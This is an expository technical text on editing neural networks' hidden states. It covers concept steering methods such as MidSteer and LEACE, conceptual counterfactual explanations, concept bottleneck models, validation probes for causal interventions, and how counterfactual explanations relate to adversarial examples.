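So far, "small" has described a change to one state. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a rule that edits every state. The rule replaces z with Az + b, where A is now the matrix of the edit, and is meant to turn one concept into another, such as "horse" into "motorcycle", in a language model or an image generator. The edited states must have the same covariance with the label "horse" as the original states had with the label "motorcycle". Of the rules that meet this condition, *MidSteer* uses the one with the smallest average squared distance between z and Az + b.

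For one pair of concepts the solution is

z' = z + t(z) · (s₂ − s₁), where t(z) = s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − m) / (s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹s₁)

Here m is the mean state, Σ is the covariance over all states, and s₁ and s₂ are the covariances of the state with the two labels. The vectors s₁ and s₂ each point along the difference of means for their own concept. The factor t(z) uses a filter to measure how much "horse" the state contains, and the rule then moves the state along a difference of patterns. A state with no more "horse" than average has t(z) = 0 and does not move.

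The definition builds on *LEACE* (2023), which finds the smallest affine rule that erases a concept so completely that no linear classifier can detect it. The same rule is the smallest under every distance that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance. For a single state, the smallest edit does depend on the distance. The probe score is a sum, so a larger change in one number can replace a change in another, and the distance determines which combination of changes is smallest. To erase a concept, however, the rule must remove the covariance between the label and each hidden number separately. A change in one number can't replace a change in another, so the best solution for each number is the same under all these distances. MidSteer's condition also applies to each number separately, so the same argument covers it.

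Gaintseva and colleagues tested the horse-to-motorcycle edit on SDXL, an image generator, and scored the images by how well they matched each word. They compared MidSteer with an older steering method, which reflects the state across a plane, and with a version of LEACE adapted for switching. All three turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, the other two methods turned it into a horse, and the motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to about 53, while with MidSteer it stayed at 70.7. MidSteer also changed pictures of cows and dogs less than the older steering method did, but it changed pictures of legislators slightly more.

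On the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, the strongest MidSteer setting reduced a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the score for unrelated concepts almost unchanged. The older steering method at the same strength did not reduce toxicity and lowered the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11.

A small average change in the hidden layer does not guarantee a small change in the output. When Gaintseva and colleagues replaced the concept of violence with peace in SDXL, MidSteer removed the most violence but also changed the images most. Its images had a distance from the originals of 134.6, compared with about 122 for the other two methods at the same strength. Some of that change may have been intended.

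The guarantee is also about the average over many inputs, whereas the doctor wants to correct one patient's state. The rule also requires the source concept to be linearly detectable in the chosen layer, because t(z) is undefined when s₁ is zero.

### Staying close to a state that is wrong

The loan applicant has good reason to want a nearby counterfactual, because her current circumstances are real and every change takes effort. The doctor, however, edits z because she believes it is wrong, so it is fair to ask why the corrected z should resemble the original.

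The usual reason to keep an edit small is that most of z is still worth keeping. The network may have missed the fracture but correctly registered the size of the heart, a pacemaker and an old scar. If the doctor replaced z with the average state of patients with fractures, the probe would output "fracture present", but z would lose everything specific to her patient. *LEACE* also argues for small edits because they preserve useful information. Its experiments on language models support this, since downstream performance was substantially better with its method than with methods that remove the same concept but change the states more.

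This answer assumes that the error is confined to one concept. Suppose the X-ray is underexposed, so the network missed both the fracture and some fluid around the lung. If the doctor corrects only the fracture, the distance term keeps the rest of the state near its faulty starting point, and the target c' still includes the probe's low prediction for fluid. Similarly, if a user corrects only "fierce" for the grizzly bear that the network mistook for an otter, the edited state may represent a fierce otter instead of a bear.

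The probe's labelled data give the true value of every concept, so before relying on proximity, researchers can test on held-out cases whether errors in predicting "fracture" tend to accompany errors in predicting "fluid". If they do, correcting one prediction is evidence against the other, and the search should give less weight to keeping the other unchanged.

*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) deals with states that are wrong in ways nobody has specified. It edits the hidden states of control policies, networks that learn to act by imitating an expert. The method first maps the state to coordinates z in which the states from expert behaviour roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero, with variance aᵢ along the i-th coordinate. It then finds the point r that minimises

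½|r − z|² + (β/2) · Σᵢ rᵢ²/aᵢ

Here Σᵢ means a sum over the coordinates. The first term keeps r close to the current state, and the second pulls it towards the centre of the expert states. The solution multiplies each coordinate by aᵢ/(aᵢ + β). With variances a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 100 and β = 1, the first coordinate shrinks by half and the second by about 1%.

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance measured from the centre of the natural states, rather than from z as in the Mahalanobis edit above. If z is already unusual, a short edit from it can still end far from any natural state. Penalising distance from the centre prevents this, but it also pulls on every other unusual state, including that of a patient whose X-ray looks strange because she has a rare disease.

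## Can an edit be sparse and realistic in its concepts?

Sparsity helps the loan applicant because a short list of changes to named features is easy to understand and act on. The doctor learns little from how many entries of a hidden state an edit changes, because those entries are unlabelled.

Networks also tend to spread a concept over many entries. Suppose that a fracture raises each of 100 hidden numbers by 0.2, that each number has a standard deviation of 1, and that the probe gives each a weight of 0.1. The probe's score then rises by 2. The edit that changes the fewest numbers gets the same score by moving a single one by 20 standard deviations. If one weight is slightly larger than the rest, L1 distance also prefers an edit of this kind, just as it put the whole change to the loan application on income. Real fractures shift all 100 numbers a little, and the upper layers have probably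 never received a number so far from its mean. (These numbers are invented.)

Researchers therefore count concepts instead of neurons. They represent each concept as a direction in the hidden layer and call an edit sparse if it moves the state along few of these directions. Adding *stripes* may change every number in the layer, but a person reading the explanation sees one change. As with loan applications, a sparse edit can still be large. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) makes this point about edits to image embeddings.

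### Conceptual counterfactual explanations

Abid and colleagues developed conceptual counterfactual explanations to find out why a network gets a particular image wrong. They start with the bank of 168 concepts that passed their accuracy test, including objects such as *mirror*, settings such as *street*, textures such as *metal* and image qualities such as *blurriness*. Each concept's probe is a linear classifier on the second-to-last layer of ResNet18, a standard image network. The direction of concept i is the unit vector vᵢ perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

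Let sᵢ be the distance of the state z from boundary i, positive if the classifier finds the concept and negative if it does not. Some concepts vary much more than others, so Abid and colleagues scale each direction by Mᵢ, the largest distance among the images used to learn the concept. One unit of *redness* is then the largest amount of redness in those images. With aᵢ for the number of units of concept i, the edited state is

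z' = z + a₁M₁v₁ + a₂M₂v₂ + …

and the search minimises

L(g(z'), y) + 0.1 · Σ|aᵢ| + 0.01 · √(Σaᵢ²)

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct label y. There is no separate distance between z and z', because the two penalties on the amounts, together known as an elastic net, take its place. The penalty on absolute values makes the explanation sparse, since a concept stays in only if it reduces the loss by more than it costs. The other penalty works slightly against sparsity. If two concepts have almost the same direction, half a unit of each costs less than a whole unit of one.

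Each amount also has a lower and an upper limit, which depend on the image. The search may not add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent. If it adds an absent concept, the result may not contain more of it than the strongest example seen. Adding aᵢ units raises sᵢ by aᵢMᵢ, so for an absent concept

0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ (Mᵢ − sᵢ)/Mᵢ

If the most striped training image lies at 4 and this zebra lies at −2, the search may add up to 1.5 units of *stripes*. For a concept that is present, the same reasoning uses Lᵢ, the lowest value of sᵢ seen, and gives

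(Lᵢ − sᵢ)/Mᵢ ≤ aᵢ ≤ 0

With Lᵢ = −3, sᵢ = 1 and Mᵢ = 4, the search may remove up to one unit. The paper's printed formula divides by Lᵢ instead of Mᵢ, which would put the lower limit in this example at +1.33, above the upper limit of 0. This is presumably a misprint, since the reported results include many negative amounts.

Abid and colleagues solve the problem by projected gradient descent. They step down the slope of the objective, move any amount that has left its range back to the nearest limit, and repeat until the amounts settle. With their default settings, every range has one end at zero, so an amount that the penalty pushes past zero is set to exactly zero. The limits therefore also help make the edit sparse.

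The rule against adding a concept that is already present depends on a yes-or-no judgment by a classifier that may be only 70% accurate. The rule can also block the edit needed in Abid and colleagues' own example, a zebra that the network mistakes for a dog because its stripes are faint. If the classifier places the image just on the striped side of the boundary, the search can't strengthen the stripes. An adjustable offset can relax the rule for weak traces of a concept, but Abid and colleagues set it to zero by default.

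### Finding planted correlations

Abid and colleagues tested whether the method identifies the right concept by training networks with known faults. In each of 20 scenarios, a network learned from 750 images to distinguish five kinds of animal, one of which appeared only with a particular object or setting, such as dogs always in snow. They took 50 images of dogs without snow that the network misclassified and checked whether *snow* was among the three highest-scoring concepts.

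They compared the method with three others. The first measures how the output responds to a tiny step along each concept's direction. The second, CoCoX, is an earlier method for conceptual counterfactuals, which they had to reimplement from its description. The third is a simplified version of their method that adds one unit of each concept separately, ignores the limits, and ranks concepts by how much each raises the probability of the correct label.

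| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Average of median ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |
| Response to a tiny step | 0.3% | 76.5 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| One concept at a time | 91% | 2.00 |
| Full method | 95% | 1.85 |
| Full method on a network without the planted fault | 4% | 32.3 |

The last row shows that the method does not merely detect the absence of snow in the images. It also found the planted concept in most scenarios when only about 20% of the training images of the affected animal contained that concept.

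The full method does little better than adding one concept at a time. It scores higher in six scenarios, lower in seven and the same in seven. Most of its lead comes from one scenario, dogs with chairs, where it scores 98% against 36%. Without that scenario, both versions average 94%. The sparsity penalty and the limits therefore contribute little to naming a single planted concept.

The limits should matter more when several concepts could explain a mistake. Abid and colleagues trained a network on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with beds. When it misclassified a dog already in water, the one-at-a-time version suggested adding both *water* and *bed*. The full method gave *water* a lower score. It has to do so whenever the classifier detects the water, because the limits then rule out adding more. The paper gives examples of this effect but no overall rate.

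They also applied the method to two medical networks. One classified 114 skin conditions and was right only 20% of the time. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis contained 259 images of the lightest skin types, 137 of intermediate ones and 24 of dark skin. The network misclassified 24 test images of this condition on dark skin, and for 23 of them *dark skin type* was among the three concepts with the most negative scores. The other network detected collapsed lungs and was trained on frontal chest X-rays. For each of 150 side views from another hospital that it misclassified, *lateral view* had the most negative score. A dermatologist and a cardiologist found these explanations plausible.

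In both cases the method identified a gap in the training data that was already known. This is good evidence that it can locate the cause of a mistake, but none of these tests measures whether the edited hidden states are realistic. For example, hospitals normally take chest X-rays from the front or the side, so an edit that removes half of *lateral view* corresponds to almost no real X-ray, even though it stays within both limits.

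### In range separately, impossible together

Limits on individual concepts also don't account for how concepts combine. For example, *grass* and *field* usually occur together, so their readings might have a correlation of 0.9. If each reading is measured in standard deviations from its mean, a photograph at (2, 2) has a lot of both, while one at (2, −2) has a lot of grass and hardly any field. If the training images range from −3 to 3 on each concept, both points are within the limits.

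The Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) from the mean, which takes the correlation into account, is

√((x² − 2 · 0.9 · xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²))

The Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). If the readings follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, about one photograph in eight lies farther from the mean by this measure than (2, 2), and about four in a billion billion lie farther than (2, −2). A sparse edit can easily produce such an unlikely point, for example by removing *field* from (2, 2) without changing *grass*.

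A joint limit would rule this out. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) uses one in a bottleneck model that predicts a score for each concept and how the scores vary together. When a user corrects several concepts, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the new scores and the predicted ones must stay within a limit, which is 9.2 for two concepts at the paper's 99% setting. If the predicted scores were at the mean in the example above, (2, 2) would pass with a squared distance of 4.2, and (2, −2) would fail with 80.

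However, the region in their model describes the uncertainty about one image, not which images exist. The model also uses these limited scores only to infer the other concepts from the correction. It sets the corrected concepts to the values the user chose, even if the combination is impossible.

### One direction, several readings

Abid and colleagues' limits can fail even for a single concept, because the directions overlap. Moving a distance t along one direction changes the reading of another concept by t times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose *grass* and *field* both have a largest reading of 4 and a current reading of −1, and the cosine is 0.6. Each limit allows 1.25 units, which is a distance of 5. If the search adds both in full, the reading for *grass* becomes −1 + 5 + 3 = 7, far above its largest reading of 4. Limiting the final readings instead of the separate amounts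 would prevent this but make the projection step harder to compute.

Overlap also affects the explanations. When Abid and colleagues removed *bed* from the bank and tested the network whose training images showed dogs only with beds, the top concepts were *sofa*, *dog*, *bedclothes*, *muzzle* and *headboard*. They regard these as useful hints. On skin images, the method sometimes returned *water* or *ashcan*, probably because those directions resemble a relevant skin texture that has no concept in the bank. Users can easily dismiss *ashcan* as irrelevant, but a misleading concept that sounded medical would be harder to spot.

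Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied overlap between concepts in photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes. Beards and neckties both occur mostly in pictures of men, so their directions are similar. In an image generator, moving along the *necktie* direction added a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. They then adjusted all the directions together, with a penalty that pushes the cosines between them towards zero. The new *necktie* direction added the tie without the moustache or glasses. Overall, the adjusted directions detected their concepts almost as well as before, although detection improved for *pale skin* and got worse for *young*.

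They also measured the damage overlap can do. They put a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a shortcut. They added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the original *timestamp* direction slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but considerably reduced it on clean images. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the network did well on both.

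Similar side effects occur in language models. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards one concept also changed its beliefs about others. The size of this effect correlated with the distance between the concepts in a map of the model's beliefs (0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so some of the overlap between the directions for toxicity and negative sentiment may reflect a real link between the concepts rather than a defect in the directions.

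### Should correlated concepts stay fixed or follow?

An edit to *grass* can hold *field* fixed, which is sparse, or let *field* change with it, which is more plausible. For example, raising *grass* by 2 from the mean while holding *field* fixed gives (2, 0), at a Mahalanobis distance of 4.6. Letting *field* rise to its expected value gives (2, 1.8), at a distance of 2.0, but changes two concepts.

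The Mahalanobis edit described earlier, rΣw/(wᵀΣw), already lets other concepts follow. It changes the reading of a second linear probe with weights u by

r · uᵀΣw / (wᵀΣw)

Here r is again the missing score, uᵀΣw is the covariance of the two readings, and wᵀΣw is the variance of the edited reading. This is the usual formula for predicting one quantity from another, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues use the same rule to update concepts after a correction. With the Euclidean edit, the second reading changes according to the angle between the probes' weights, which may not match how the concepts occur together. Laguna and colleagues counteract this by including the other concepts' predicted values in the target.

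Holding the other concepts fixed is the better choice for finding out what a network relies on. If adding a necktie also adds a moustache, we can't tell which one changed the output. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) makes this point about measuring a network's sensitivity to concepts. A doctor who corrects a finding is instead supplying evidence about a patient, and that evidence can bear on other findings. Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler. If a user tells the model that the bird's main colour is yellow, the model should also assign a higher probability to a yellow crown.

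On photographs of birds and everyday objects, updating correlated concepts along with the corrected one made corrections more effective than in bottleneck models that update only the corrected concept, especially when the user made only a few corrections. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also noticed that these updates can go wrong when a confirmed concept is set to the 95th percentile of its training scores, a common way of entering corrections. If the model had already predicted a higher score, confirming the concept lowers its score, and the scores of positively correlated concepts fall too. They therefore require every correction to move the score in the direction the user intended.

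A correlation between concepts doesn't show what would happen if someone changed one of them. A man who shaves off his moustache keeps his tie, but a model trained on the celebrity photographs might remove both. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) mentions an alternative that passes changes along a graph of causes and effects. This could leave the tie unchanged, but someone has to supply or learn the graph.

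Their own model goes further and also updates variables that have no names. A list of concepts is rarely complete, so they add 20 of these variables to hold whatever else the model needs for its prediction. When a user corrects a concept, the model updates the variables according to how they vary with it. They tested this on birds after cutting the list from 112 concepts to 22, and on animals after cutting it from 85 to 9. The model predicted better than its competitors, and corrections remained effective. But a user who changes one named concept may now also change 20 variables that she cannot inspect, so a short list of concept changes no longer describes the whole edit.

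### Generating a whole set of concepts

In the bird data, all images of a species have the same concept labels, so the 200 species produce at most 200 combinations of the 112 concepts. If a user changes one concept of a correctly described bird, the result will usually match no species in the data. To change the bird into another species realistically, the user has to change every concept that differs between the two.

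In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024) train a model to produce such a replacement in a single step. The model represents each image by a set of continuous variables, predicts all the concepts from these variables, and then predicts the class from the concepts. Dependencies between concepts can pass through the shared variables, so the model doesn't have to make the unrealistic assumption that concepts are independent. It also doesn't need a full table of concept combinations, which would have more than a million entries for just 20 yes-or-no concepts.

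When the user asks for a different class, a second network generates new variables from the current variables, concepts and class, and the desired class. The model turns these new variables into a complete new set of concepts. Training rewards sets that lead to the desired class and penalizes differences between the old and new variables. In Dominici and colleagues' example, a knee X-ray shows bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the model predicts grade 2 arthritis. Removing the bone spurs doesn't change the grade. The counterfactual for grade 1 keeps the bone spurs and removes the narrow joint space.

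The new model's counterfactuals were scored for sparsity by counting the changes beyond the fewest that the data show to be necessary, and for plausibility by their overlap with real sets of concepts. Across three data sets, 98.5% of them led to the desired class, compared with 94.3% for the best of four existing generators applied to an ordinary bottleneck model. On birds the figure was 99.0%, while two methods that search step by step reached 66.2% and 78.7% and could take hours to find one counterfactual. The new model's counterfactuals were the sparsest or close to it on every data set. On a data set of simple shapes, their plausibility score was 25 percentage points higher than that of two competitors.

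The model is not guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, and it needs concept labels for training. Training the generator together with the classifier also changes how the classifier makes predictions. In a version of the shapes data where colour was closely tied to the class, changing the colour had an effect of 0.17 in an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.02 in the new one. The new model therefore depends less on a misleading cue, but its counterfactuals cannot explain the decisions of an already trained network.

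## When does an edit merely fool the probe?

Laguna and colleagues search for an edit to the hidden state that moves the probe's output towards the value the doctor asked for. Attackers run the same kind of search on image classifiers, and in one well-known case the result was a turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle. A concept edit could fail in the same way if it changed the probe's output to "fracture present" but didn't change whatever the later layers use to detect fractures.

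### The dispute over inputs

Wachter and colleagues argued that adversarial images do not work as explanations because attackers use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many pixels, and because the doctored images do not come from a "possible world". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Changing a single well-chosen pixel is usually enough to mislead an image classifier, so a sparse change can still be an attack. Other attacks still work after somebody prints the doctored image and photographs it with a cheap camera, so such images can occur in the real world.

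They conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same but differ in semantics, meaning whether the changed numbers stand for something a person understands. The same minimisation could produce both "Your income was too low", which helps to explain a refusal, and "This pixel was not red enough", which does not explain why an image got the label "building".

Freiesleben denies that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same. Suppose a classifier is right about every input that has a right answer. We can still start from a handwritten 3 and find the nearest image that the classifier labels as a 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and this classifier makes no mistakes. A counterfactual may be classified correctly or not.

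He adds a less important difference, which is how close each must be to the original input. An adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purposes, but a counterfactual has to be the nearest input that changes the decision. Otherwise it may include changes that had no effect. If an applicant sees an approved version of her application with a higher income and a different gender, she may conclude that gender mattered, even if the model doesn't use it.

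Freiesleben's example of the applicant who invents two pets also counts against using semantics as the dividing line, because everybody understands what the number of pets means.

Pawelczyk and colleagues show that adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations use similar calculations. DeepFool, a standard attack, approximates the score near x by a linear function with weights w, then takes the step −f(x)w/|w|², the shortest one to the decision boundary. For the loan applicant, this step leads to £42,000 and 1.4 open loans, the same point that Wachter and colleagues' search approached as λ grew.

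Pawelczyk and colleagues bound the distance between the two answers for any score that is linear near x. If both methods use Euclidean distance and aim for the boundary, and λ is the weight on missing the target, the distance works out at

|f(x)| / (|w|(1 + λ|w|²))

It shrinks as λ grows and is smaller for applicants who were already close to approval. In experiments with neural networks on data about incomes and about criminal defendants, Wachter and colleagues' search and two standard attacks ranked the changes to the features in almost the same order, with average rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97.

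The calculated result is advice if the applicant really earns £42,000 and an attack if they only write that figure on the form, but the calculation is the same in both cases.

### The true label of a hidden state

To apply Freiesleben's test to a concept edit, we need to know the true label of the edited state z'. A person can look at an altered photograph and say what it shows, but nobody can do this with the numbers in a hidden layer. Freiesleben's definition covers only inputs that have a true label, so if z' has none, it does not count as adversarial, however badly it misleads the doctor.

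We can't tell whether an edit merely fools the probe by checking whether the probe's new reading is true of the input. If the patient's X-ray does show a fracture, the new reading is correct, so the edit would pass this test even if it changed nothing that the later layers use. And if a user edits the hidden state for a photograph of a grizzly towards "polar bear", the new readings are false of the photograph, so the edit would fail even if the network now processed the state exactly as it would a polar bear's.

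The other option is to ask what the state represents within the network. If the network has missed a fracture, "no fracture" is false of the patient but is the right reading of z. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) take this view in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, where a good probe outputs the value that the network encodes, even when that value is wrong about the input. This is the right standard for concept edits, but it is hard to apply. If a real X-ray produced z', a radiologist could label it, but often we know of no such X-ray, so we have to judge z' by its effect on the later layers.

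Freiesleben's requirement of strict proximity doesn't help either, because it selects the smallest edit that produces the desired probe reading, whether or not the later layers respond.

### Would names for the neurons settle it?

Browne and Swift hope to find the missing semantics in the hidden layers. If we knew what each hidden neuron stood for, we could say that a network labelled an image "building" because neuron 41435, which generally responds to hubcaps, had an activation of 0.32, and that it would have chosen "car" if the activation had been 0.87.

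The example is admittedly contrived. Researchers found one neuron that responds to several kinds of sports ball, but another responds to cats, foxes and cars, and some respond to nothing recognisable. Combinations of neurons may be just as meaningful as single ones, so the number of candidates is practically endless.

Even a perfect list of names wouldn't show whether an edit merely fools the probe. For Browne and Swift, a neuron means "whiskers" to the extent that it reliably correlates with whiskers, and researchers measure that correlation on natural activations. After an edit, neuron 41435 is at 0.87 because somebody set it there, and the image still contains no hubcap. A name lets a person understand the edit, but it doesn't show that the later layers treat the edited state like one from an image with hubcaps.

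### Checking with a second probe

Canby and colleagues check edits with validation probes. They test BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where it should rank "locks" above "lock". The edit changes the hidden state at the gap so that it represents the subject, "boy", as plural. It should leave a second concept unchanged, the grammatical number of the noun just before the gap ("keys").

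They score each edit on completeness and selectivity. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's probabilities for the edited concept are to the target. If the edit is meant to switch a concept that has two values, completeness is the probability the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the probabilities for the other concept. It is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the largest possible change.

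Suppose that after an edit the validation probe gives "plural subject" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The probability it gives to the other noun being plural has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. The largest possible fall was 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625. Canby and colleagues measure reliability as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 0.74 here. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, which matters because an edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity.

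They trained the editing probes on 40% of the sentences and the validation probes on a different 40%, and tested the edits on the rest. They also chose the validation probes' training sentences so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were statistically independent, because otherwise a probe for the subject's number could have learned to rely partly on the other noun. In BERT's final layer, the validation probes correctly classified the subject's number 99.4% of the time and the other noun's number 88.4% of the time.

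Three of the six editing methods in the comparison, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, are adversarial attack algorithms. Here they attack a small nonlinear probe instead of an image classifier, and can change each number in the hidden state by at most a fixed amount. AlterRep trains a series of linear probes and moves the state to the desired side of their boundaries. INLP and RLACE remove the concept instead of giving it a new value, so the validation probe should assign equal probability to singular and plural. The table shows results for the final layer, using the edit strength at which each method was most reliable.

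| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Attack on a nonlinear probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | New value, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

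Completeness was between 0.73 and 0.89. It would have been close to zero if the attacks had fooled only the probe they targeted, because the validation probe would have kept giving the old value. So an edit made by an attack algorithm is not automatically an adversarial example. Although the attacks greatly changed the reading for the other noun, AlterRep was better only in the last layers. In layers 1 to 9, all three attacks were more reliable than AlterRep. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in those layers.

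An edit scores higher on selectivity when it leaves other concepts unchanged. That is fair here, because the number of boys doesn't determine the number of keys. But an edit that corrects one finding and realistically changes correlated findings with it would score lower.

Canby and colleagues also fed the edited final-layer states to the part of BERT that chooses the word. Without edits, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of cases. For most edit strengths, AlterRep reduced this accuracy to nearly zero. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so BERT was systematically choosing the verb for the new number, which shows that AlterRep did more than fool the probe. The attacks could reduce accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower.

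### Editing without a probe

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) presents HDMI, a method that edits the hidden state without a probe, using the language model's own scores for the next word. To make the subject plural in "The key … on the table", HDMI moves the hidden state in a direction that raises the score for "are" and lowers the score for "is". In the final layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant, so the best direction is the weight vector for "are" minus the weight vector for "is".

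An edit that only aims to raise the score for "are" can raise the score for "is" even more. If the weight vector for "are" were u and the one for "is" were 2u, moving along u would raise "is" twice as much as "are". When Khorasani and colleagues dropped the part of the objective that lowers the old word's score, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81. They ran this experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Wikipedia sentences like those that Canby and colleagues used.

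On these sentences, the full method had a reliability of 0.87, against 0.77 for AlterRep and 0.42 for FGSM. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, HDMI reached 0.89, AlterRep 0.49 and FGSM 0.61. HDMI did worse in one of the other grammatical tests with Llama, where its selectivity was only 0.47 and its reliability 0.63, while FGSM reached 0.96. Some of its advantage on the small model may come from poor probes, since the editing probe was only about 70% accurate on some Pythia tasks.

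An edit made through a probe directly targets the probe's reading, so we have to check whether the output changes accordingly. HDMI cannot fool an editing probe because it targets the output directly, but it may do so without changing the concept, which we also have to check. For example, it might make the model prefer the word "are" without making it represent a plural subject.

Khorasani and colleagues rely on validation probes for this check. They mostly edit the final layer, where the state already contains the model's preference for "is" or "are". A validation probe could predict the subject's number from that preference alone, so a high completeness score there is weak evidence that the model now represents a plural subject.

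HDMI would not suit the doctor in any case, because she would have to choose the diagnosis before making the edit.

### Blind spots that both probes share

A validation probe can misread an edited state for the same reason as the editing probe. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so attackers who cannot inspect a classifier can train a substitute on the same task and craft adversarial examples against it. Two probes for the same concept in the same layer are related much as a classifier and its substitute are. Freiesleben also notes that adversarial examples farther beyond the decision boundary transfer better. Completeness could therefore rise with the strength of an edit even if the edit only fooled the probes.

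Canby and colleagues partly guard against this. They trained their validation probes on separate sentences in which the two concepts were independent. When they repeated the tests with linear validation probes instead of nonlinear ones, the ranking of the methods in each layer stayed the same. These precautions make it unlikely that the results depend on quirks of one training set or one type of probe.

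Other probes do not help if the misleading pattern is present in all natural activations. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 100, a second linear probe trained on fresh data would learn nearly the same weights as the first. It would also indicate complete success for the Euclidean edit, even though that edit could give the later layers as little as 2% of the usual signal. A nonlinear probe may not do better. If the states with and without the concept are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible classifier is linear.

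The validation probes were also trained only on unedited states. Canby and colleagues use this to explain the low completeness of INLP and RLACE. No English sentence has a subject noun that is neither singular nor plural, so the probe's training data included no states without number, and its output on such a state may mean little. They think edits that give a new value are less affected, because a corresponding sentence exists, with "boys" in place of "boy". But the edited state may still differ from the state that sentence would produce. Running the sentence through BERT and comparing the two states would be a more direct test.

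The strongest reply to the objection is to measure the edit's effect on the output, which does not depend on any probe. In the BERT experiment this effect is easy to interpret, because the correct verb form depends only on the subject's number. It is harder to interpret in an X-ray classifier. If the output stays the same, the edit may have only fooled the probe, or the network may not use information about fractures. If the output changes, the edit may have acted through a pathway that natural activations leave inactive.

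A validation probe on a later layer, like the one Oozeer and colleagues used, can test whether the change survives further processing. But a language model's residual stream carries an added vector forward from layer to layer unless something cancels it, so a later probe may detect an edit that no layer has used.

### Realistic states can fool a probe too

Requiring edited inputs to be plausible does not stop them from fooling a classifier, so the same requirement may not stop edited hidden states from fooling a probe. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare C-CHVAE, a method designed for counterfactual explanations, with NAE, a method designed for adversarial examples. Both search for realistic changes using a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic input, and an inverter, which finds the code for a given input. They then look for the smallest change to the code that changes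 the classifier's decision about the generated input.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the objectives for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are identical if both methods use the same generator and inverter and the counterfactual method doesn't have to hold protected features, such as race, fixed. In their experiments on the income and defendant data, the average rank correlation between the two methods' changes ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. The constraint that keeps counterfactuals realistic also keeps adversarial examples realistic. Freiesleben regards realistic inputs that the model has not seen as the dangerous adversarial examples.

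A probe has the same weakness because it also makes mistakes on natural activations. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95% of X-rays without a fracture, and a researcher has stored the hidden states of 10,000 such X-rays. The probe will wrongly indicate a fracture for about 500 of them. Even if an edit may only move to a stored state that the probe classifies as "fracture", it can end at one of these 500. The result is an on-manifold adversarial example for the probe, because the state came from a real X-ray but that X-ray shows no fracture.

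The search may even favour such states. The doctor starts from a state in which the network has not registered a fracture, and the nearest state with the desired reading may well be another state without a registered fracture, just across the probe's boundary. A more accurate probe would make fewer of these mistakes on natural activations, but the weak X-ray probe of Laguna and colleagues makes a great many.

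## Does it matter if the edited state never occurs naturally?

A probe can be wrong even about a state that came from a real X-ray, so plausibility doesn't guarantee that an edit is sound, though it might still be necessary. Researchers who work on counterfactual inputs require plausibility for several reasons, not all of which apply to hidden states.

An impossible change is useless as advice. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) gives the example of a customer who is told he was refused credit because he needs to earn a negative amount of money. To catch such cases, it proposes finding the nearest real example that the model correctly puts in the same class as the counterfactual, and checking that the counterfactual is about as close to it as other real examples of that class are. This reason for requiring plausibility mostly doesn't apply to a concept edit, because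 the doctor never looks at the numbers in z' and nobody has to bring them about.

A model's output for an impossible input is also untested. A credit model trained on applicants with zero or more open loans will compute a score for an applicant with minus one, but no training data constrained that score. This reason applies fully to hidden states, because the upper layers g learned only from natural activations. Their response to any other activation depends on how they happen to extrapolate.

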